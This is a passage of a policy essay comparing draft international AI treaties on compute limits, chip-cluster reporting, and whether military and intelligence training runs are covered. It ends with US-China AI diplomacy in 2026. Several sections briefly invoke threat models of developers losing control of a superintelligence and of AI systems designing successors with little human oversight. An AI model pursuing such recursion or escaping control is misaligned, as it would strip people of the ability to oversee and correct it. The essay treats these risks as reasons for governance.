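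If this limit refers to 16-bit performance, a data centre just below it could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in under four months, using 8-bit numbers at half the rated speed. It would need more than three years to reach 10^25 FLOP, where ControlAI's brief requires a training licence. The brief's two limits therefore work together about as well as MIRI's two do, but at a higher level. ControlAI's chip limit would work much less well with MIRI's training limit.

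### Why the definition covers every supercomputer

A government laboratory that trains no AI models will not reach a training threshold, but it may still have to declare thousands of chips. The MIRI definition of a cluster gives "every supercomputer" as an example. Many supercomputers are used for weather forecasting, physics or engineering, and some belong to defence laboratories.

El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is one of the best known. The laboratory helps maintain the American nuclear arsenal and uses the machine to simulate weapons that the United States no longer tests. El Capitan has a peak speed of about 2.8 million TFLOP/s on 64-bit numbers, the usual format for such simulations. By the TPP formula, this equals about 11,300 H100s, or 700 times the limit. Its capacity for AI is higher still, because its processors are faster on shorter numbers.

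Under the MIRI agreement, the United States would have to register El Capitan and accept monitoring of its use, even if it ran only weapons simulations. The Miotti draft would presumably require a report too, since a machine this size would reasonably count as a large concentration of hardware. Neither text makes the duty depend on the machine's purpose.

The text is less clear about supercomputers built only from general-purpose processors. A covered cluster consists of AI chips or hardware that someone could effectively repurpose for AI. An older machine may not fit that description, even though the example includes every supercomputer. The notes by Scher and colleagues support the broad reading, in which the agreement requires monitoring if an owner could configure the chips to train or run AI and the total is above the limit.

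The proposal acknowledges that militaries and intelligence agencies may have data centres above 16 H100-equivalents for purposes unrelated to AI, and may not want any monitoring there. The agreement would still require some verification, but the methods could vary with the sensitivity of the site. One rack of 72 modern chips is enough to put an agency under the rule, so the rule would affect far more than a few well-known machines.

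Exempting non-AI machines would still be a mistake. A supercomputer used to simulate explosions can train a model the next day, and one with El Capitan's capacity would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a day. If governments could keep such machines off the register by declaring a non-AI purpose, the largest computers would be the easiest to exempt. The broad definition is justified for machines of this size, even though it makes the treaty harder for defence ministries to accept.

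### Finding the small clusters

The case is weaker for small clusters, which are harder to find. Scher and colleagues say that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. They admit that the 16-chip limit is likely to be challenging and say they chose it partly because lower limits would be even less feasible.

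Detection methods change as clusters shrink. Satellites are very useful for spotting sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents, somewhat useful at 1,000, and of no use at 100. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, which would hardly stand out in an office building. Authorities would have to find them through mandatory reporting, sales records, informants and the monitoring of black markets. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The lower figure would be enough for 6,250 clusters of 16.

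Their timetable reflects these difficulties. Authorities would begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They would take up to two years to find the rest. This is hard to reconcile with the article, which gives every Party 120 days to register all its clusters. Many states would probably miss that deadline without intending to hide anything.

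The timetable roughly matches how long clusters of each size would need for a banned training run. A cluster of 1,000 H100s needs 12 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, and authorities should find it by day 10. But a cluster just below one of the cut-offs could finish a banned run before authorities find it. Ninety H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in 130 days, and authorities might not find them until the second year.

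Most chips are in a small number of large facilities, so the authorities would account for most of the world's capacity early on, but a high percentage can be misleading. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a 2026 proposal under which the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were at sites open to American auditors, with China able to check American chips in the same way. If a country had a million H100-equivalents, the other 1.5% would amount to 15,000, which together could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in less than a day. To enforce a limit that low, the authorities would need to know the size of the missing groups of chips as well as their share of the total.

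Limits built into the chips could eventually make the size of a cluster less important. *Keep the Future Human* describes chips that would perform only a licensed amount of training or inference before they needed new permission. Scher and colleagues estimate that sufficiently secure mechanisms are two to five years away and would take further time to install, so until then inspectors have to know where the chips are.

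ControlAI's higher limit would exclude most of the clusters that are hardest to find. It suits a scheme that starts licensing training at 10^25 FLOP, but a ban at 10^24 needs a chip limit closer to MIRI's, even if authorities will miss some of the smaller clusters. When they do find one, the low limit still helps, because anyone who has kept 17 H100s together without declaring them has already broken the rules. The authorities can then act without first proving what the chips computed.

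## How each draft treats government, defence and intelligence training runs

Authorities can act against a ministry's undeclared cluster only if the treaty applies to the ministry. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil name the military in their ban, while the two MIRI texts bind the state in general terms, along with everyone under its authority. Both methods cover most government training, but the cases they leave out differ.

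### The Miotti draft names the military

Article II of the treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* explicitly includes the military in two bans. The ban above 10^24 FLOP covers "civilian or military" development, possession and use. The separate ban on human-level AI, superintelligence and other highly dangerous systems applies "for civilian or military purposes".

In the Miotti draft, the state undertakes to prohibit military development, but the article doesn't add that the state itself will refrain from it. A government might outlaw large training runs, let its own army carry one out, and claim to have kept its promise. That argument is weak because military development is mostly the state's own work, so a promise to prohibit it would mean very little if the state were exempt. The International Court of Justice dealt with a similar gap in its 2007 judgment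 in Bosnia's case against Serbia under the Genocide Convention. That convention obliges states to prevent genocide without expressly forbidding them to commit it, and the court held that the first duty implies the second. A court would probably read the Miotti draft in the same way, although the draft could have avoided the question by stating the duty expressly.

Because the draft names the military in some clauses, it is less clear whether the other clauses cover it. The draft requires "any entity" that develops or uses a system between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP to show that it follows safeguards. That would ordinarily include a ministry, but the ministry's lawyers could argue that the drafters meant to exempt military systems of this size, since the two bans mention the military and this paragraph does not. I would be surprised if Miotti and Wasil intended that, but mentioning the military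 here too would have ruled out that reading.

The same problem is worse in Article VIII, which requires "civilian artificial intelligence developers", but not military ones, to share evidence of dangerous development, dangerous capabilities and suspected violations. Governments must report the same kinds of evidence, so other states should still learn what a military laboratory discovers if the laboratory tells its government and the government passes it on. An engineer who wanted to report evidence without going through either would have to rely on the draft's whistleblower protection, which applies to "any individual".

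### The MIRI agreement binds the state without naming its army

In the agreement by Scher and colleagues, the article on training does not mention armies, defence ministries or intelligence agencies. Each Party agrees to ban training runs above the limits, and neither to conduct them nor to permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct them. The duty to report smaller runs is worded the same way.

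The promise not to conduct such runs is the one that binds the government's own projects. Under the international law of state responsibility, anything a state's organs do in their official capacity counts as an act of the state, and those organs include its armed forces and intelligence services. If the American National Security Agency trains a model above the limit, the United States has conducted the run. A secret domestic order authorising the project would not excuse it, because a state cannot use its own law to justify breaking a treaty.

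The promise not to permit such runs covers companies, universities and anyone else under the state's authority. MIRI's *Summary* describes the agreement's first article in the same two parts. Signatories may neither develop superintelligence themselves nor let others within their jurisdiction work towards it.

Several other passages confirm that the drafters expected to cover government work. The technical body must adapt its monitoring to how sensitive a cluster is for national security, which would be pointless if sensitive clusters were exempt. Whistleblower protections cover public officials and contractors. The notes on the training article list classified data among the material inspectors may find in a training set. Scher and colleagues' introductory paper also names covert state-backed projects inside member countries as a threat that could make the agreement fail.

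The MIRI agreement has no clause excluding national defence, and its examples of activities that might qualify for a carve-out are safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A government could still argue that states do not give up control of their defence through general words, and that a treaty meant to cover armies would name them. This argument has some basis in practice, since the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI leaves out national defence, and Robert Trager and colleagues titled their licensing proposal, which Scholefield and colleagues review, *International Governance of Civilian AI*. But the convention excludes defence expressly, as states usually do when they want it left out.

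The better reading, then, is that the agreement covers military training by implication. In a dispute, this reading would have to rest mostly on the articles, since states would ratify those and not the authors' notes, and I think the articles are enough to support it.

### Why nobody has to prove a purpose

The MIRI agreement forbids a Party to develop superintelligence or to "seek to develop" it. That rule alone would be hard to apply to a defence ministry, which could say that its model only translates intercepted calls and refuse to release any documents about the model.

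Article II applies to any AI development that violates the limits in the training article and that the Coalition Technical Body has not explicitly authorised. Such development "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

Suppose the ministry trains its translation model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the limit, without authorisation. A state that objects has to establish how large the run was and that nobody authorised it. The ministry can dispute either fact, but it cannot defend itself by showing that the model is for translation. Some countries' drug laws similarly presume that anyone who carries more than a certain quantity intends to sell it. Those laws often let the accused prove otherwise, but the MIRI agreement has no such provision.

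The presumption has its most serious effect in Article XII, which allows states to take "Protective Actions", including sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. A state must have credible evidence of activities "aimed at developing or deploying ASI" in violation of the agreement. Because of the presumption, evidence of an oversized and unauthorised run meets this requirement, even without evidence of the other government's intentions. The action must still be necessary, proportionate and a last resort.

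So a translation project that costs about $5 million, at MIRI's price for training compute, could help justify an attack on the data centre that ran it. That is harsh for a model about the size of gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download. The proportionality requirement should prevent such an attack in practice, but the presumption applies equally to a run slightly over the limit and one a thousand times over it.

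How the presumption applies below the ban is less clear. If the ministry trained a model with 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP and never reported it, it would break the training article but might not violate "the limits", which the MIRI agreement does not define. The book draft, published with If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, later refers to models created by declared training "within the limits of Article IV". This suggests that the limits are the caps on compute and that declaring a run is a separate duty. If so, the unreported run would still be a violation, but other states would need evidence of its aim before they could treat it as an attempt at superintelligence. States would argue about a secret run just under the cap, so the definition of "limits" should settle such cases.

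The Miotti draft contains no such presumption. It has less need for one because its ban above 10^24 FLOP applies to a system regardless of the developer's aim, and because the draft does not authorise states to attack each other's data centres.

### The book draft and the word "shall"

The book draft treats government training in nearly the same way as the MIRI agreement. It has the same promise not to conduct or permit runs above the limits, and the same presumption, with the International Superintelligence Agency as the body that can authorise a run. Like the MIRI agreement, it does not mention the military in its training article and makes monitoring depend partly on national security. For the same reasons, it covers state programmes by implication.

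Each Party "shall not develop" superintelligence under the book draft, but the later MIRI agreement changes this to "does not develop". Treaty drafters normally use "shall" for a legal obligation, so a reluctant government could argue that the present tense only describes a policy. That would be a strange reading of a document that is presented as an agreement and provides for sanctions. The argument also would not exempt a government from the ban on large training runs, because both texts use "agrees" there, and both keep "shall" for the duty to report smaller runs. But Scher and colleagues gain nothing obvious from the change, and a negotiator should restore "shall not".

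### "Ideally" in the conditional treaty

Scholefield and colleagues write that their treaty would "ideally" cover AI models developed by companies and public bodies, for civilian or military purposes. This wording is more detailed than the Miotti draft's "civilian or military" because it separates who develops a model from what the model is for. It would cover a company's chatbot, a contractor's targeting software, a health ministry's diagnostic model and an army laboratory's planning tool.

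However, "ideally" makes the scope a preference. In the next sentence, the paper says more firmly that, for the treaty to be effective, its parties "would need to include the US and China". The three researchers evidently regard the two countries' membership as necessary and military coverage as desirable. None of the provisions they list specifically requires a state to submit a defence model for audit, so negotiators could leave out military models altogether and still claim to have followed the list.

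The word "ideally" seems deliberate, since the Existential Risk Observatory kept it in its own summary of the paper. It may reflect what governments are likely to accept. Recommendations are supposed to guide what negotiators insist on, though it is a little unfair to read this one as a treaty article, since it doesn't bind states. The paper is firmer elsewhere, omitting "ideally" when it rejects an exemption for an international research institute.

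If states copied the sentence into a treaty unchanged, it would not require them to include military models. A government could agree that coverage would be ideal but say that circumstances did not allow it. Without that one word, the sentence would be clearer about government programmes than anything in the Miotti draft or the two MIRI texts.

### Bilge's treaty and *A Narrow Path*

Scholefield and colleagues report that under Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, only the joint laboratory may develop models above 10^23 FLOP. Taken at face value, this rule bars armies as well as companies. But the review does not discuss how the treaty treats defence programmes, and such a rule can have exceptions. That the rule covers military training is therefore a reasonable inference, not an established fact.

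The aims of *A Narrow Path* also suggest that it would not exempt state laboratories. The paper aims to prevent rogue superintelligence and build an international oversight system that "does not collapse over time". An exemption would fit badly with both aims, since a government that suspected its rivals of using it would have little reason to keep supporting the system. However, these aims do not establish whether a defence ministry would need permission for a particular run. Miotti's work on both documents is also not enough reason to assume that the phrase "civilian or military" in the Miotti draft applies to *A Narrow Path*.

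### An intelligence agency trains a model

The earlier example of a 5 × 10^24 FLOP run makes the differences in wording easier to judge. It is above the ban thresholds in the two MIRI texts. It is also above the Miotti draft's cap, even if the agency used 8-bit arithmetic and the treaty converted operations by bit length, which would reduce the count to 1.25 × 10^24. For this example, the conditional treaty's threshold, which the AI safety institutes set, is assumed to be lower than the run's compute too.

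Both MIRI texts forbid an intelligence agency from carrying out the run at home, because the agency is part of the state. The Miotti draft also forbids it, because it bans both civilian and military development. That covers the Central Intelligence Agency, which is a civilian body, and the National Security Agency, which belongs to the defence department. I doubt that any court would accept the objection that intelligence work is neither civilian nor military, because people normally use the two words together to mean everything.

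The conditional treaty would count the model as public-sector and "ideally" require audits. Bilge's treaty would reserve a model of this size for the joint laboratory, assuming no exception for states.

Two texts that cover an agency equally can still burden it very differently. Suppose a French intelligence agency wants to do a smaller run of 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which both MIRI texts allow with oversight. France would have to report the run under either text. Under the book draft, the treaty's agency would keep the information to itself unless it found a violation. Under the MIRI agreement, the technical body would share it with the United States and China.

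### A defence contractor trains it instead

Governments buy much of their military technology from private companies. If a ministry orders a prohibited training run from a contractor, the MIRI agreement can apply in two ways. Under the rules on state responsibility, a run that a company carries out on a government's instructions can count as the government's own. Even if it does not, the company is still within the state's jurisdiction, and the agreement bars the state from permitting the run.

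The distinction affects who is to blame. If the contractor trained the model on its own initiative and hid it, the government could say that it never permitted the training. The agreement's first article is stricter because it obliges each Party to "prevent" the development of superintelligence as well as prohibit it. The presumption would bring an oversized run under that article. A government would have some defence if it had seriously tried to supervise its contractors, but none if it had ordered the run.

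The Miotti draft's ban clearly covers a company that builds a military model, because "military" describes the development rather than the developer. But the draft's duty to share evidence of danger applies to "civilian" developers. A defence contractor is a civilian company doing military work, so it could argue that the duty does not apply to it.

The conditional treaty describes this case most exactly, as a private-sector model for military use, subject once more to "ideally".

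Responsibility is harder to assign if the contractor uses a subsidiary in a country outside the treaty. Neither MIRI text defines "jurisdiction", which can mean a state's territory, though states also claim authority over their citizens and companies abroad. This hardly matters if the ministry directed the work, because the state would still be responsible for the run. But if the company acted alone, governments might disagree about whether they are responsible for such a subsidiary.

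### A military base abroad

Suppose American forces train the model at a base in Germany, and both countries are Parties. The United States would be in breach of the MIRI agreement, because the promise not to conduct such runs has no geographical limit. The Miotti draft's ban has no such limit either, so under both drafts the country that owns the programme would still be bound if it moved the programme overseas.

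Germany's position is less clear. It must not permit a banned run by any entity within its jurisdiction, but agreements on visiting forces usually divide jurisdiction between the host and the sending country. Germany could argue that the United States is responsible for the base. The duty to declare chip clusters is unclear for the same reason, because it covers clusters within each Party's jurisdiction. A thousand H100s on the base could complete the run in about 58 days, and each government might plausibly expect the other to register them.

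The draft articles by Scher and colleagues require the country where a suspected site is located to grant access to it. Germany would thus have to open an American base on its territory to inspectors, which it may have no power to do. The Chemical Weapons Convention has wording that would solve this problem. It allows inspections on a state's territory and "in any other place under the jurisdiction or control" of that state. Scher and colleagues quote this passage as the model for their own inspections, but their articles leave out control. Adding "or control" would put the duty on the United States, which runs the base and can let inspectors in.

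The agreement makes it difficult to move the computers to a base in a non-Party country. Any transfer of AI chips needs the technical body's approval, with a presumption of denial when the recipient is outside a Party state. The article restricts transfers as well as sales, so it should still apply if an army argues, as it probably would, that it is only moving its own property.

The Miotti draft names the military, so it clearly covers the work of visiting forces at an overseas base, but it does not specify which government must let investigators in. Each state agrees to negotiate a protocol for independent evaluators "within their borders", and such a base is inside another state's borders. The conditional treaty's recommendations do not settle the point either, although they suggest that an international institution might carry out inspections.

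### An ally's servers

In the last case, a defence ministry writes the training code, sends it to a data centre in an allied country, and downloads the finished model, without needing any soldiers abroad.

If both countries are Parties to the MIRI agreement, at least one of them is in breach. The ministry's government might say that the data centre conducted the run, but then the ally would be in breach for permitting it within its jurisdiction. The ally might say that the ministry conducted the run by remote control, which would put the ministry's government in breach. According to the notes on chip production, the technical body would monitor chips in a Party's territory even when a customer outside the treaty rents them, so the ally's data centre should still be monitored when its customer is foreign.

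Training by an ally outside the treaty is harder to cover. If the ally trains the model as a favour and hands over the result, it is not obvious that the ministry, or any entity within its country's jurisdiction, has conducted the training, so the training article alone might not apply. The wider ban in the first article probably does, because it forbids a Party to seek to develop superintelligence "by any means". A state that commissioned the run would be seeking to develop the system through someone else, and the presumption establishes that the system was meant to be superintelligence. This is a good argument, but it needs two articles and a presumption to establish what the training article could have stated directly.

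Scher and colleagues deal with cooperation across borders much more carefully in their article on banned research than in their article on training. The research article also forbids states to assist banned research, including by funding, procuring or hosting it. Scher and colleagues explain that this keeps every state responsible when the work is divided, for example when a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. The training article has no such list. Adding the list there would cover both a ministry that procures a training run and an ally that hosts it. The book draft also includes the list in its research article but not in its training article.

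The Miotti draft bans military possession and use of a system above the compute cap, so a defence ministry may not keep such a model no matter who trained it or where. Both MIRI texts mainly restrict new training and let people go on using existing models, so identifying who conducted a run matters more under them.

Under the conditional treaty, the model would be a public-sector model for military use, but institutes in two countries might have a claim to audit it. Scholefield and colleagues cite a view that institutes may be able to carry out evaluations that need high security clearance only on models from their own jurisdiction, and would have to accept each other's results. The ally's institute could end up auditing the ministry's model, or each institute could decide that the other was responsible for the audit.

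### Who gets to interpret a general clause

On most of these points, a competent lawyer would reach the right answer even if the treaty did not use the word "military". The word is still worth including because the first person to decide whether a classified project falls under the treaty will probably be a lawyer inside the ministry that wants to run it. No court or foreign inspector will review that lawyer's advice unless somebody discovers the project. A lawyer who has to infer that "Party" includes an intelligence agency has more room to give the ministry the answer it wants than one who reads that the ban covers civilian and military development.

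The MIRI wording is better in another respect, because it forbids the state itself to conduct a run instead of only requiring it to prohibit one. A treaty could easily combine the two approaches by having each Party promise not to conduct training runs above the limits for any purpose, including military and intelligence purposes, and not to permit, procure or host them anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. This would make the obligations clear, though governments that want to protect their defence projects would find them harder to accept.

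| Draft | Wording | Coverage of state programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti draft | Each state prohibits "civilian or military" development, possession and use above the cap | Express for the ban; implied for the safeguards below it |
| MIRI agreement | Each Party agrees not to conduct runs above the limits or permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so | Implied |
| Book draft | Same formula as the MIRI agreement | Implied |
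| Conditional treaty | "Ideally" covers private and public sectors, civilian and military use | Express, but only as a preference |
| Bilge's treaty | Only the joint laboratory may develop models above 10^23 FLOP | Unclear; the rule suggests coverage |
| *A Narrow Path* | Aims for lasting international oversight of AI | Unclear; the aim suggests coverage |

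## The case for and against covering military programmes

A clause that binds armies and intelligence agencies is fairly easy to write, but governments also have to accept it. Supporters argue that an uncontrollable AI is equally dangerous whoever trained it. Opponents mostly agree about the danger but would start with civilian AI, because they expect negotiations over military systems to take much longer.

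### An uncontrolled system threatens everyone

Scher and colleagues want a halt mainly because they think developers are on course to lose control of a superintelligence. Training sets a model's parameters automatically, and nobody can say with certainty why the finished model made a particular choice. A defence laboratory would train its models the same way. Its guards and security clearances might stop spies from stealing the model, but they would not make the model's goals easier to check.

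An essay in AI Frontiers discusses an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors with very little human oversight. If a state attempted this, even its allies would have good reason to be gravely concerned, because a loss of control would threaten them too. Britain can live with American nuclear missiles because it trusts the American government not to fire them at Britain, but that trust would not protect it from an AI that the American government could not control.

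Military rivalry may also make developers less careful. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) argue for regulating civilian AI first, but they also warn that competition between armies can become much more severe than competition between firms, and that states behind the technological frontier may have the strongest incentive to neglect safety. They cite the first nuclear test in 1945, which went ahead although, by their account, scientists on the project saw a small risk that it would ignite the atmosphere.

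Besides loss of control, Scher and colleagues list the danger that AI capabilities could undermine deterrence and tempt a state to strike first. Military programmes are the most likely source of such capabilities, so a halt that excluded them would do little to reduce this risk.

### One training run, two uses

A general-purpose model has no fixed use when its training starts. A model that can summarise intercepted messages can also summarise medical records, and a company may sell the same model to hospitals and to an air force. Any treaty that exempts military training therefore needs a way to tell which runs are military.

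Trager and colleagues define civilian AI as all AI except what is built "under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes", such as military or intelligence work, so a model that a company develops independently stays civilian even if an army later buys it. Their introduction instead bases the distinction on the technology's "application context", which would make the same model civilian in a hospital and military in a cockpit. The first definition works better for a limit on training because an official can apply it before a training run begins.

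An exemption for military programmes would also give governments a way to avoid the limit. Suppose a treaty bans civilian training above 10^24 FLOP and a company wants to train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The government could put the project under its defence ministry, leave the same engineers in the same data centre, and describe the purpose as military planning. Other states might suspect a commercial purpose, but the documents that could settle the question would be classified. After the run, the company could build products on what it had learned.

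A military exemption would cause trouble even if every government used it honestly, because a rival that could not see inside an exempt project would have to guess its size and might start its own to be safe. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. An exempt American or Chinese military would have little catching up to do, since its government could give it the country's best chips and hire the researchers who had lost their jobs because of the ban.

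Nuclear safeguards already contain a military exemption. Under the standard safeguards agreement for states without nuclear weapons, a government may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for military uses other than explosives, such as submarine reactors. Critics have long worried that a state could use this provision as cover for making a bomb. But the state must at least tell inspectors how much material it has withdrawn, whereas a blanket exemption for military AI training would not require it to disclose even the number of training runs.

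### A coalition of rivals

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that rival powers could accept limits on their own armies, because rivals have often fought side by side when they faced a more urgent threat. Athens and Sparta joined forces against Persia. Britain and France fought Russia together in the Crimea 39 years after the end of the Napoleonic Wars, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan. The Western Allies worked with the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany, despite Churchill's lifelong opposition to communism.

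MIRI asks governments to treat superintelligence as a threat at least as serious as the Nazis. Governments that did so might accept large costs. American spending on the Second World War peaked at more than 40% of GDP, and MIRI expects a halt to cost far less. It also argues that deterrence would not be enough, because threats would not stop some powerful actors who badly want the wealth and power that superintelligence might bring. The coalition would therefore have to make it impossible for anyone to build superintelligence unsafely.

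The comparison rules out a military exemption, because a member whose army tries to build superintelligence is helping to create the common enemy. MIRI contrasts its agreement with nuclear non-proliferation, which tries to stop a dangerous technology from spreading while some states keep it. MIRI's agreement would stop anyone, including superpowers, from developing superintelligence.

MIRI admits that the comparison is imperfect, since people may object that the threat is not clear, not external or not something a coalition can defeat. It expects the threat to become clearer with time. Another difficulty is that the halt might have to last for decades, whereas the longest alliance on MIRI's list, between the Chinese parties, lasted ten years. MIRI itself says that coalitions last only as long as the threat does. It could reply that this threat would last until somebody learned to build superintelligence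 safely, but governments would have to keep believing in it all that time without anything as visible as an invading army.

A more serious problem is that wartime allies did not have to give up their weapons or show them to each other. The United States and Britain hid the atomic bomb project from the Soviet Union while all three were fighting Germany, and Soviet spies infiltrated it anyway. Under the MIRI agreement, each member would have to let others check that it had no secret programme, a kind of openness that those allies refused. The wartime alliance is good evidence that enemies can cooperate against a greater danger, but much weaker evidence that they would open their laboratories to each other.

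One reader of *The Coalition* preferred the model that MIRI rejects. The reader hoped that the United States and China would follow the example of Washington and Moscow, which worked to stop the spread of nuclear weapons while keeping their own. Each would share the benefits of AI with its allies and keep the technology from everyone further behind. The reader thought this would be much less risky than the two powers fighting each other to prevent AI's development, and easier for their defence ministries to accept. But the plan depends on both governments realising how hard the system is to control before either builds it, and an arms race would leave them little time to find out.

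### Starting with civilian AI

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Each state would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would check whether the state's rules and oversight met an agreed minimum. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting AI chips to those countries. Civil aviation works similarly. A United Nations agency audits each state's safety oversight, and the United States can bar the airlines of a country that falls short.

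They give three reasons for starting with civilian AI. First, in 2022 companies produced the overwhelming majority of cutting-edge models, and American firms invested about $47 billion in AI, compared with an estimated $3 billion from the federal government. Second, leading states were already discussing domestic rules, so international rules were a natural next step. Third, arms control is slow and often fails, and they did not want it to delay the regulation of companies.

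Trager and colleagues hoped states could agree on the structure of the new body within six months of a summit. Arms negotiations rarely move that fast. Formal talks on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty began in 1981, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1987.

A delay like that would matter more for AI than for missiles. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given ability, which over six years would amount to a factor of 3^6, or about 730. A run of 10^24 FLOP would then achieve what took 7 × 10^26 FLOP when the talks began, more than the largest training runs of late 2025 used. A treaty that took six years to negotiate could therefore come into force with a limit that no longer restrained much. Anyone who believes that excluding military programmes would save several years has a strong reason to exclude them.

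Secrecy is the main reason to expect a treaty to exempt military programmes. Defence ministries do not like to show foreigners what they are working on, and training data could be especially revealing. For example, the data a signals intelligence agency uses to train a model might show whose calls it can intercept. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information.

Trager and colleagues worry about protecting even commercial secrets. They want national regulators to deal with the companies, partly because countries with leading laboratories fear that foreign inspectors would help the technology spread. They also call for special care to stop states from using the monitoring body to acquire that technology. Governments that need this reassurance about commercial systems would surely need more for military ones.

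Civilian rules could still influence armies. Trager and colleagues point out that military technology usually depends on civilian technology and supply chains, so safer civilian AI should make military AI somewhat safer. People could come to expect armies to meet civilian standards, and inspectors could test their methods on companies before trying them on more sensitive sites. Trager and colleagues also consider work on military AI urgent and want it to proceed "in parallel", so their disagreement with MIRI is partly about what order to do things in.

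### Whether the narrower regime would work

Supporters of full coverage can reply that states have opened defence sites before. Under the INF Treaty, Soviet inspectors monitored the gates of a rocket-motor plant in Utah for years, while Americans did the same at a missile factory in Votkinsk. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers military facilities and lets inspectors into them. These examples show that inspection is possible despite secrecy, though counting missiles at a gate reveals less than examining a training run.

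Opponents of covering military programmes can point to the Biological Weapons Convention, which covers them but created no inspectorate. The Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme for years after ratifying it. An AI treaty that covered military programmes without any means of checking them might restrain only honest states. A treaty limited to civilian programmes would at least avoid military commitments that nobody could verify.

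The first reason for starting with companies may also weaken as training grows more expensive. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calculates that the largest run in 2030 could need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and hundreds of billions of dollars of cumulative investment, which only the richest companies and states could afford. He suggests that the United States and its allies might train frontier models in partnership with companies, at highly secure sites. He thinks this could be more peaceful and less prone to misuse than a project run by one company or state. But if the partnership answered directly to governments and did security work, it would fall outside the definition of civilian AI, and a civilian-only regime would not cover the world's most powerful models.

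The harm done by exempting military programmes depends mainly on what the treaty requires of everyone else. Under the proposal by Trager and colleagues, companies could keep developing frontier models if they met the agreed standards, so they would have little reason to move their work into a defence ministry, and the exemption would not make military projects larger. But if a treaty banned companies from training above 10^24 FLOP and exempted armies, anyone who wanted to build a larger model would have to do it for an army. The most dangerous research would therefore move to the places where outsiders can see least.

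A civilian-only scope is therefore a reasonable first step for a licensing scheme, or for audits like those in the conditional treaty, as long as negotiations on military AI continue alongside. It is a bad fit for the Miotti draft and the two MIRI texts, because a ban that exempts militaries would defeat much of its purpose, even though covering them may well take longer.

### The exclusions in European law

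Existing AI rules tend to exclude defence. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion covers both public and private organisations, so a contractor's targeting software can qualify as easily as an army's own. Because of the word "exclusively", a system sold to both the army and hospitals stays under the Act, and so does a military system later put to civilian use. Under the same paragraph, the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security.

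The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI goes further on defence, and Article 3 excludes defence matters altogether. A state also need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these respect international law, including human rights law, and the state's democratic institutions. The article also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Most training runs would therefore fall outside the convention, even if a company carried them out.

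*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports similar exclusions across its sample of twenty countries and blocs outside the leading AI powers. States often govern defence AI through unpublished documents, "whose absence from the public record cannot be distinguished from non-existence", so other governments cannot tell whether an exempt army follows strict internal rules or none.

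These exclusions show what states have come to expect from AI regulation, but they are weaker evidence than they seem about what states would accept in a treaty on superintelligence. The EU left out defence partly because national security is the responsibility of its member states, and the Act's preamble describes international law as the more appropriate framework for military AI. The Council of Europe had no choice, because its founding statute of 1949 excludes national defence from its work. Neither exclusion was based on a judgement that states would reject a shared limit on the size of training runs.

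### What governments accepted in 2026

No government appears to have formally proposed or endorsed a treaty that limits training compute. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the political will for the agreement they proposed did not yet exist. A year later, President Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

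After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements, which are almost identical except that the American one has "super intelligence" where the Chinese one has "AI". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so its use does not mean that the talks are about superintelligence as the treaty drafters define it. Neither quoted passage mentions military AI or training compute.

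On 29 September, Trump and six American technology companies signed a voluntary accord. Its terms include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. None of these limits the size of a training run or concerns military AI, and the companies' promises do not bind the government's programmes.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail about the dialogue on 10 November. The US and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These exchanges would help lay the groundwork for audits, but they would not oblige either country to stop a training run.

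Trump and Xi discussed military AI at their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had reached a narrower understanding that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

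The Shenzhen understanding rests mostly on Bessent's account. VOA did not find it in any of the written statements released after the talks. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi wanted to keep AI "under human control", without specifically mentioning the military. By 28 November, when Udinmwen (2026) wrote *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government had explained how the understanding would work in practice.

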